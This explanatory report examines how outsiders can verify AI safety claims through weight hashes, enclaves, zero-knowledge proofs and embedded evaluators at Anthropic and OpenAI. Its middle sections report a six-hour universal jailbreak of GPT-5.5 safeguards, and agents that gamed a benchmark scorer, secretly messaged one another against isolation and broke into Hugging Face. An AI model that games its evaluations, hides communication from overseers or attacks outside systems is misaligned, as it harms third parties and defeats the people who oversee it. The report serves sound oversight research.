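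## How can outsiders know that the tested model is the one in use and was trained as claimed?

Even when a test is secure and well designed, its results apply only to the system tested, and the developer may release a different one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including those in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

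OpenAI also hired other outside testers, and it reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they had found. That is useful evidence, but blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding another six hours of experts trying to find a new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says the new safeguards may be robust but objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for it.

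### Why the two versions can differ

Some differences between the tested model and the one in use are deliberate and useful. Evaluators who want to know the most a model could do ask for a version without its protections. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute versions with some guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. These tests cover only parts of the product or its worst case, so somebody still has to test the whole product as customers will use it.

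A developer can also make or save money by deploying a model that differs from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version customers find most useful may not be the one that does best in an audit, so a developer has a reason to submit one and sell the other. Song lists ways to cut costs after release, such as sending some requests to a smaller model when servers are busy, storing the weights less precisely, dropping earlier parts of a long conversation, or giving the model less time to reason. A customer who sees only the answers cannot detect such changes if they affect few enough requests. Sometimes a company installs the wrong file by mistake.

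### A fingerprint for the weights

A hash can identify a model, just as it can identify an enclave's software. The developer hashes the file containing the weights and publishes the result. Like the commitments in zero-knowledge proofs, this hash commits the developer to those weights without revealing them. An evaluator can then attach the hash to a test result, and anyone can ask whether the model on sale has the same hash.

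Bucknall and colleagues suggested that developers could give each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about it. A hash can also serve as the identifier, and the developer cannot reassign it to another file. But somebody has to compute the hash from the weights actually in use. If the developer does that alone, it can keep reporting an old model's hash while running a new one.

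Even a harmless change to a model's file gives it a new hash. Developers often store the weights with fewer digits, for example, which saves memory and leaves the model's behaviour similar. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed models. They suggest that a developer could sell the full model and cite the audit of the compressed one as a fair approximation.

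Their results show how rough the approximation can be. The compressed Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam in the enclave, while a more precise version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. The GPU version also had more room for text, so compression may not explain the whole gap. An auditor who tested the compressed model for dangerous knowledge could underestimate how much customers could get from the more precise one.

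### Tying the score to the product

The signed audit record described earlier links a score to the hash of the model that earned it. Schnabl and colleagues add a second enclave, which serves customers:

1. The enclave downloads the audit record from a public log and includes it in its own attestation report.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights. The enclave computes their hash and stops if it differs from the one in the audit record.
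3. The customer checks the attestation report and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A customer who received a dangerous answer could show a regulator the signed statement as evidence that the audit had missed something. The developer could not reply that the answer came from a different model, unless it claimed that someone had broken the enclave.

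The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about nine minutes. At the prices in the paper's results, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The paper's summary puts the ratio at 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an unprotected processor. The researchers expect enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements of GPU enclaves suggest it would be lower still.

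The size of the best models is a bigger obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, says that current enclaves are typically unsuited to serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Nvidia's newer systems, which encrypt the links between dozens of GPUs, may change that. The participants still thought that proving which version of a model is running was achievable with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want such proof, since it would expose an employee or intruder who tampered with the model.

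### Proving a score without trusting a chip

An attested score is only as reliable as the chip maker's signing keys, which researchers have extracted from fully updated machines. A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting the chip maker, because anyone can check the mathematics. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer runs the model on a set of test questions and publishes each answer with a proof that it came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. Anyone can then add up the score.

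Publishing every answer also lets outsiders look for problems that the test's designers never considered, such as a face-recognition model whose high overall accuracy hides worse results for women and people with darker skin. But a competitor could train a copycat model on the same answers. The developer can instead keep the answers private and add a proof that the score is correct, though outsiders then cannot look for other problems.

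The published score shows only that a model with this hash exists. A dishonest developer could prove the score of a well-behaved model and sell a different one. South and colleagues therefore let customers challenge an answer from the live service by asking the developer to prove that it came from the model with the published hash. The customer gets the answer at once and the proof later.

Random challenges can catch a developer that swaps models only occasionally. If 10% of answers come from the wrong model, 30 random challenges have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% come from the wrong model, the same chance takes over 300 challenges. The developer must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge, or it will use the right model for those.

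The developer also has to read the questions to make the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the harm by having the two sides agree on how to score the model, then having the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the questions. The developer therefore cannot adapt the committed model to the questions. It can still train its next model on them, so each set of questions can be used only once. An evaluator who wants to test several generations of models with the same secret questions still needs an enclave.

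South and colleagues worked with small models, including image classifiers and nanoGPT, a small imitation of GPT-2. Each token needed its own proof, but computers could make the proofs in parallel. The table shows how much model sizes have grown. Its older figures come from Solberg's comparison.

| System | Largest model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
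| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations, 512 tokens | Yes, by design |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds, 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

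*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek model into a form that lets a developer prove its answers came from the model, with proofs that stay the same size however long the computation. In April 2026, Bicakci called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). But seven months later, Solberg proved the answers of a 32-billion-weight model on one GPU, at about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

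At that rate, proofs for 1,000 such requests would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on the GPU. They would take up about 141 GB, and checking them would take one processor core over five hours. An auditor could do this for an open-weight model. For a secret model, the developer would need a system like FlashProve, whose proofs are much smaller and hide the weights.

### Catching a swap by running the model again

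Someone who already has the weights can do a simpler check by running the same prompt again and comparing the answers. The comparison isn't easy, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 0.4 to 100 four times. If it adds them one at a time, the total rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and the total rounds to 102. Now suppose this total is the model's score for one possible next word, and another word scores 101. The order of addition then determines which word the model writes. Every later word depends on that one, so the two answers differ from that point on.

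GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding and can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. A checker therefore shouldn't compare two complete answers. It can instead feed the provider's answer to its own copy of the model, one token at a time, and count how often the copy predicts the same next token.

Solberg measured how one common substitution affects that count. On Wikipedia text, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 95.5% of positions. If honest repeat runs agree 99% of the time, an honest provider would produce about 10 mismatches in 1,000 tokens and one using the 8-bit version about 45, a clear difference. In a 50-token reply, the expected numbers are half a mismatch and just over two, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the provider used the 8-bit version for only one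 request in 20, a checker who pooled all the replies would need over 30,000 tokens and a very precise estimate of the honest rate.

These figures apply when the model always picks its top choice. Most chatbots pick at random among the likely words, so the checker also needs the random numbers that the provider used. With activation fingerprints, the provider sends a short digest of the model's activations with each answer. Song notes that these fingerprints and re-run tests work only for someone with the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers. Of these, a customer of a closed model has only the visible part of the prompt.

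Allowing for honest rounding errors also lets a dishonest provider skip some computation undetected. A model reading a long text gives most words very little attention, and a provider could skip the least important ones. Song measured how much computation a provider that knew exactly what to skip could save while staying within normal rounding error. With a small Qwen model, the saving was 12–15% at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Skipping this work would barely change the answers, so it matters more to a customer paying for the computation than to a safety auditor.

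A faster method checks a random path through the model's calculations. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole run of Llama-2-7B, and the customer checked the path in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

For a secret model, the developer could log every request and answer, commit to the log, and let an enclave re-run a random sample. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed how to keep such a log complete and secure, and Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that allows for differences between runs. The weak point is that a developer could leave an answer from a different model out of the log. Customers could check for this if they received a signed receipt with each answer and looked up a few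 receipts in the log. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits on demand, and sampling for a constant stream of requests.

### What the weights' fingerprint leaves out

A chatbot contains more than its weights. GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks include a fast classifier that picks out text about cybersecurity and a second model that decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also watches for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, and it gives vetted security professionals answers that it refuses to others. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same weights and get different results.

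| Change after the test | Does the published hash of the weights still match? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| More training, or compression | No | The new hash, which doesn't show how much changed |
| A small add-on set of weights | Yes, if the hash covers only the main file | A hash of everything the enclave loads |
| New hidden instructions to the model (the system prompt) | Yes | An attestation report that covers the prompt |
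| A weaker filter or monitor | Yes | A hash of the filter's own weights, rules and thresholds |
| A new tool, such as web search | Yes | A hash of the tool's software, but not of the web pages it finds |
| Looser rules for some customers | Yes | Tests from several kinds of account |

If OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.5 changed only the monitors, the hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. A hash of the whole configuration would have been more useful. If OpenAI had given the institute that hash for the launch version, the testers could have seen at once that their version was different. They would still have needed a working copy of the launch version and enough time to test it.

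Some systems already cover more than the weights. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt its enclaves may run. Song's design commits the provider to the weights, the hidden instructions, the number format and the rule for choosing words, without revealing them. It does not cover text from other models, including outside classifiers like OpenAI's monitors, which would need their own commitments. It also does not check whether the information a tool returns is true.

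A complete fingerprint would also change very often, because developers adjust filters whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. They shouldn't delay these fixes to keep an old certificate valid. One compromise is to publish each new hash with its date and a short description of what changed, so that evaluators can decide whether to repeat their tests. The developer would write the descriptions, but an evaluator could still spot an unexplained change.

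### Claims about training

Some promises concern how a developer trained a model, such as which data or how much computing power it used. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers keep a record of training, including the data in order and copies of the weights saved along the way. A verifier would repeat a few stretches of training and check that they led from one copy to the next. Models temporarily do better on data they have just seen, so the verifier could also look for this effect as evidence that the developer used the recorded data. In a separate paper that year, Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, which inspectors could match against such records. Both plans required the verifier to handle secret weights and data somewhere both sides trusted.

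Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that requirement, but training is much harder to prove than a single answer. Every training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network far smaller than large language models. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

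*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents complete proofs of training for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the hidden data or model, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The audits cause little or no loss of accuracy, but the method reveals the architecture, which frontier developers also want to hide.

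Liang and colleagues prove only the result of training, so the work does not grow with the length of the training run. The developer shows that its committed model reaches a certain score on text the auditor chose. In the paper's tests, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. This is a good way to check a claim about what a model can do, but it is no evidence of how the developer made the model, since a company that had copied a rival's weights would pass just as easily.

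Methods for checking claims about the amount of computing power used in training are at an earlier stage. According to the AViD report, two research groups are working on zero-knowledge proofs of the computation used in training, and the participants named training as a direction for future research. A developer can show that it used at least a certain amount by producing the records of a long run. However, rules are more likely to set a maximum, and it is much harder to prove that a developer stayed under one.

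### Proving that something did not happen

A proof covers only the data and calculations that a developer discloses or commits to. To show that a developer did not do something, a verifier also has to rule out that the developer did it with data or calculations outside the proof.

Outsiders can partly check what a model was not trained on. If a developer proves that its weights came from a committed dataset and nothing else, a search can show that a particular document is not in that dataset. But the search would miss a reworded copy unless it was designed to look for one. The developer could also start from an older model that had already learned the document, or train on text that such a model had written. The proof therefore has to cover the starting weights and the origin of any artificial data, which may require tracing several earlier models.

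Without a proof of training, an auditor can check how well the model predicts the text in question. Liang and colleagues' method can prove the result while keeping the model secret. Unusually good predictions suggest that the developer trained on the text, but ordinary ones are only weak evidence that it did not, since small models in the contamination experiments gained almost nothing from training on a few copies of a test. An evaluator checking whether a developer trained on the evaluator's secret prompts faces the same problem, and would also have to reveal the prompts unless the check ran inside an enclave.

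A developer could get around limits on computing power by proving every detail of a modest training run while a larger one went on in another building. Shavit's 2023 plan therefore included tracking the supply of AI chips, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND outlined another approach at the workshop, which tests a chip's memory. An inspector could, for example, fill most of the memory with random data and later ask for parts of it back. A chip that can return them promptly has little room left to train a large model.

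That test works only on chips the inspector knows about, and those chips can do little useful work while it runs. Sensors that record a data centre's power use are less disruptive and reveal fewer trade secrets. Researchers at the workshop were using power readings to tell broad types of AI work apart, but the readings are too coarse to show what data a model was trained on.

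## Do auditors learn more by working inside the company?

An auditor working inside a company can ask staff what they knew about a problem and why they released a model anyway. Outsiders cannot learn this from proofs or power readings. The auditor can also read incident records and look for evidence that the company did not think to offer. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with some of the access its employees have. An outside investigation at OpenAI that summer had already shown that visitors can find out a lot, though a company can still withhold much from them.

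### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

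OpenAI then invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

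Testing the model's answers to set questions would not have uncovered any of this. The investigators needed the messages, about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

They also had to work within narrow terms. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
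3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The agreement did not cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

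The investigators could not question the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check whether the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The investigators got much better data by asking follow-up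 questions, but only because OpenAI chose to answer them.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. It wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two datasets in another. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

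The records were also wrong in about 7% of the transcripts, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot, but better fakes would have been harder to detect. METR has since argued that companies should treat their logging tools as critical to security. Cryptography would help only partly, because a hash can show that nobody changed a log after it was written, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

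### What the public got to read

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the rest. They could also state at the top whether any cut had removed something important without an explanation, and they wrote that none had, except where noted in the text.

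That statement is reassuring, but the three authors admit to another pressure. METR depends on good relations with developers, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls when drafting and redacting the report, although they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and, unlike the Hugging Face investigators, does not need to be invited. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger California's incident-reporting rules, which define a critical incident narrowly.

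The day before it reached terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The team at OpenAI got nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff, but did not get the other access on the list.

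### Anthropic's terms

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

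The six cannot see customer data or exchanges with lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the model's architecture, because evaluators may work for its competitors too. But it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, and Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained, which improves on the summer's terms. Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it for money, and METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

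Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle tier get more information than those at the bottom and can publish without approval. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

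### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, partly to meet its promise of outside assessment under the September accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
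| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Not announced | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

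OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company can also request delays in publication.

Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects staff from being misquoted and the company from gossip, but it also restricts evidence that evaluators can get only by working on site.

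Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main readers are the researchers it is helping. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company can learn a lot from such a contractor, but the public should not count the contractor as an auditor.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three former OpenAI safety researchers who criticised the terms, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in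 access despite Altman's promise.

### The argument over publication

The companies gave up some control only after a dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

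The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry what they learn to a rival. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such rules protect secrets but shrink the pool of people who can do the job. They could also make staff more guarded around the evaluators.

More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors from reprisals, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Financial Express' opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. The company could still correct errors, and the published version would record the evaluator's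 conclusion, the reason for each cut and any serious disagreement. That would work better than letting the company decide what to withhold, provided the reviewer did not owe the job to the company.

### What deeper access buys

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) offers a scale for comparing these arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels rise as auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own claims.

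At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess risks across the whole company. The third and fourth are meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and the fourth includes continuous checking. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

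The scale distinguishes between observing a company continuously and being able to check its evidence independently, while the phrase "employee-level access" combines the two. METR's team at Anthropic can observe the company continuously, but it still relies on records and tools that Anthropic controls, as most employees do. An auditor at the top of the scale has to consider whether the company has prepared a false set of files, which an employee usually does not, and so needs ways to check evidence without trusting whoever supplied it. Enclaves and proofs could provide some of these, though on their own they cover only a small part of what a company does.

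Evaluators can also see a lot without working inside the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reviewed that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report after receiving five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR publicly reported that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Around the same time, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models, a comparison that a team embedded at a single company could not make.

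### A desk or an enclave

| | Embedded evaluators | A test in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What they can reveal | Incidents, internal use of models, code, decisions and staff opinion | The result of an agreed computation on one model |
| The evaluator's secret tests | The developer may see them, since it supplies the computers | Hidden from the developer unless someone breaks the enclave |
| The developer's secrets | Evaluators learn many and promise to keep them | Evaluators learn only what the agreed output reveals |
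| Evaluators served | A few people whom the company trusts | Potentially many, once the set-up works |
| A new question | Evaluators can ask it the same day | Both sides have to approve a new program |
| The developer's control | It can narrow the scope, cut the report or end the visit | It can refuse the test, but cannot quietly change the agreed program |

Embedded evaluators have an advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. With access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, they found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits have not verified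 the fixes. The researchers could have run a known attack against a copy of the monitor in an enclave, but that would not have shown them how the monitor fitted into the rest of the company's systems, which is where they had to look.

The same pilot shows that working inside the company has drawbacks for the evaluator. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These precautions are sensible for protecting OpenAI's code, but evaluators can't expect a secret benchmark to stay secret once they enter it on such a device. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

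Enclave tests do not guarantee publication either, as AVERI's confidential report on Gemini shows.

Speed is harder to compare. OpenAI agreed the terms of the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July, and the report came out four weeks later, which is fast for a 91-page study. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an enclave test with real secrets. Embedded evaluators probably save time on later questions because they do not have to negotiate each one, while enclaves should save time when other evaluators want to run similar tests.

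Working inside the company is not enough when so few people do the auditing. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell objects that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six reviewers than none. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, is more positive and hopes the arrangement becomes standard across the industry.

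METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need developers' fees and can be selective about the work it accepts. But a company that dislikes its findings can still invite another evaluator next time. The same is true of enclave tests, because the hardware enforces the terms of a test only after the developer has agreed to hold one.

### Using both

The argument for embedding auditors is that companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan for slowing the pace of AI progress, and METR asks for much the same access when it investigates accidents. The argument for enclaves is the one Bucknall and colleagues make for mutual privacy. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to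 many outside auditors with more independence and less access. They want rules to specify the access, data and computing power each kind of audit needs.

The two approaches can also make up for each other's weaknesses. An embedded evaluator could have compared the UK AI Security Institute's faulty copy of GPT-5.5 with the version OpenAI was about to launch and reported the mismatch. After release, the evaluator could check that the hash in an enclave's report belongs to the model that customers and staff use, and find out what the company did about a bad score.

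An enclave could give embedded evaluators things that a company will not hand over in person. METR could run secret prompts from its own computers instead of typing them into a laptop that Anthropic owns. OpenAI could have loaded the deactivated research model into an enclave with no outside connection and let the Hugging Face investigators question it there. That would have been much harder than the Gemini tests, because the investigators would have wanted to watch the model act as an agent, with the tools and the shared software store it had in July. OpenAI would also have needed to be sure that a model which had just helped to break into another company could not get out of the enclave.

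## Which safety promises could these technologies check, and which could they not?

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can confirm that a particular computation ran on a particular model. That is enough to check some safety promises, but others concern a whole company or what it would do in future. The table lists the best available check for each of seven typical promises.

| Promise | Best available check | What the check reveals | What remains unverified |
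|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored below our danger threshold" | A secret test in an enclave, with the grading done inside | The score, and which model and test produced it | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether the model recognised it as a test |
| "Outsiders tested this version" | A signed record containing hashes of the model and the test | That the test took place | How good the test was, and whether the evaluator could report freely |
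| "The released model is the tested one" | A hash of the whole configuration, reported by the enclaves that serve customers | A fingerprint, and how often it changes | Versions running elsewhere, including inside the company |
| "We excluded these data" | A proof that the weights came from a committed dataset, plus a search of that dataset | The search result and, with current methods, the architecture | Reworded copies and anything an earlier model passed on |
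| "Our internal controls work" | An auditor inside the company who stages attacks on the controls | A great deal, but only to the auditor | Systems that the auditor did not sample |
| "We would halt development above this risk" | Nothing in advance; later, records of computing use | Roughly how much computing ran, and for what kind of work | What the company would do under pressure |
| "Weights are protected" | Attestation of the machines that run the model, logs of the decryption key, and staged thefts | Parts of the security design, to the auditor | Any copy kept somewhere else |

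### Promises about one model

The first three promises depend on one another. A low score means little if customers use a different model from the one tested, and a matching fingerprint is of little use unless someone seriously tested that model.

"Outsiders tested this version" is the easiest promise to prove, but a signed record of a ten-question test would be enough to prove it. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it supports. In their sample conclusion for the lowest assurance level, they note that the audit lasted three weeks and used only an API. An enclave's signed record could include similar details, such as the number of prompts and the kind of access.

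### From a published threshold to a signed result

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that gives usable help with more than 5% of requests about making chemical weapons. Most of the steps below come from the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues.

1. The two sides turn the threshold into a pass mark. A test covers only a sample of possible requests, so a dangerous model could get lucky. With 1,000 prompts, a sensible pass mark is 38 usable answers or fewer, because a model with a true rate of 5% would do that well less than one time in 20. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time. With only 100 prompts, the same standard would allow just one usable answer, and the 3% model would fail about four times in five.

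2. The evaluator writes the prompts and a program to grade the answers, and a regulator agrees to both. The evaluator then publishes a hash of them, so that nobody can substitute an easier test. The developer publishes a hash of the complete configuration it plans to release, including filters and hidden instructions.

3. Both sides check the attestation report and send in their encrypted files. The enclave recomputes the hashes and stops if either differs from the published one. Otherwise it runs the model, and the grading program counts 31 usable answers.

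4. The enclave signs a record of the two hashes, the count and the pass mark, and posts it to a public log.

5. A third party, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, downloads the record. It checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the enclave's software matches the public source code, and that the regulator approved this test. It also checks that the pass mark fits the 5% threshold and that the developer's live service reports the same configuration.

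The hospital now knows that the model on sale gave usable answers to 31 of 1,000 prompts, without having seen any of them.

The pass could still be undeserved. If the grading program misses one usable answer in five, the real count is nearer 39 and the model should have failed. The evaluator can estimate this error by grading a sample of answers by hand, as AVERI's staff did with Gemini's. The developer could also keep retesting the model until it passed. A model with a true rate of 5% would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of ten tests with fresh prompts. The hospital could notice this only if the enclave had to log failures as well as passes.

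The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues has already produced signed results of this kind. They ran 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a safety benchmark, and the model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time. Nobody had set a limit for that figure, so the result was neither a pass nor a fail.

### Promises about a whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe a "completeness problem". Auditors must know that they are seeing everything that matters, but a small action, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying weights out on a USB stick, can have large consequences. They conclude that nobody can be highly confident about a company's risks after studying a single AI system.

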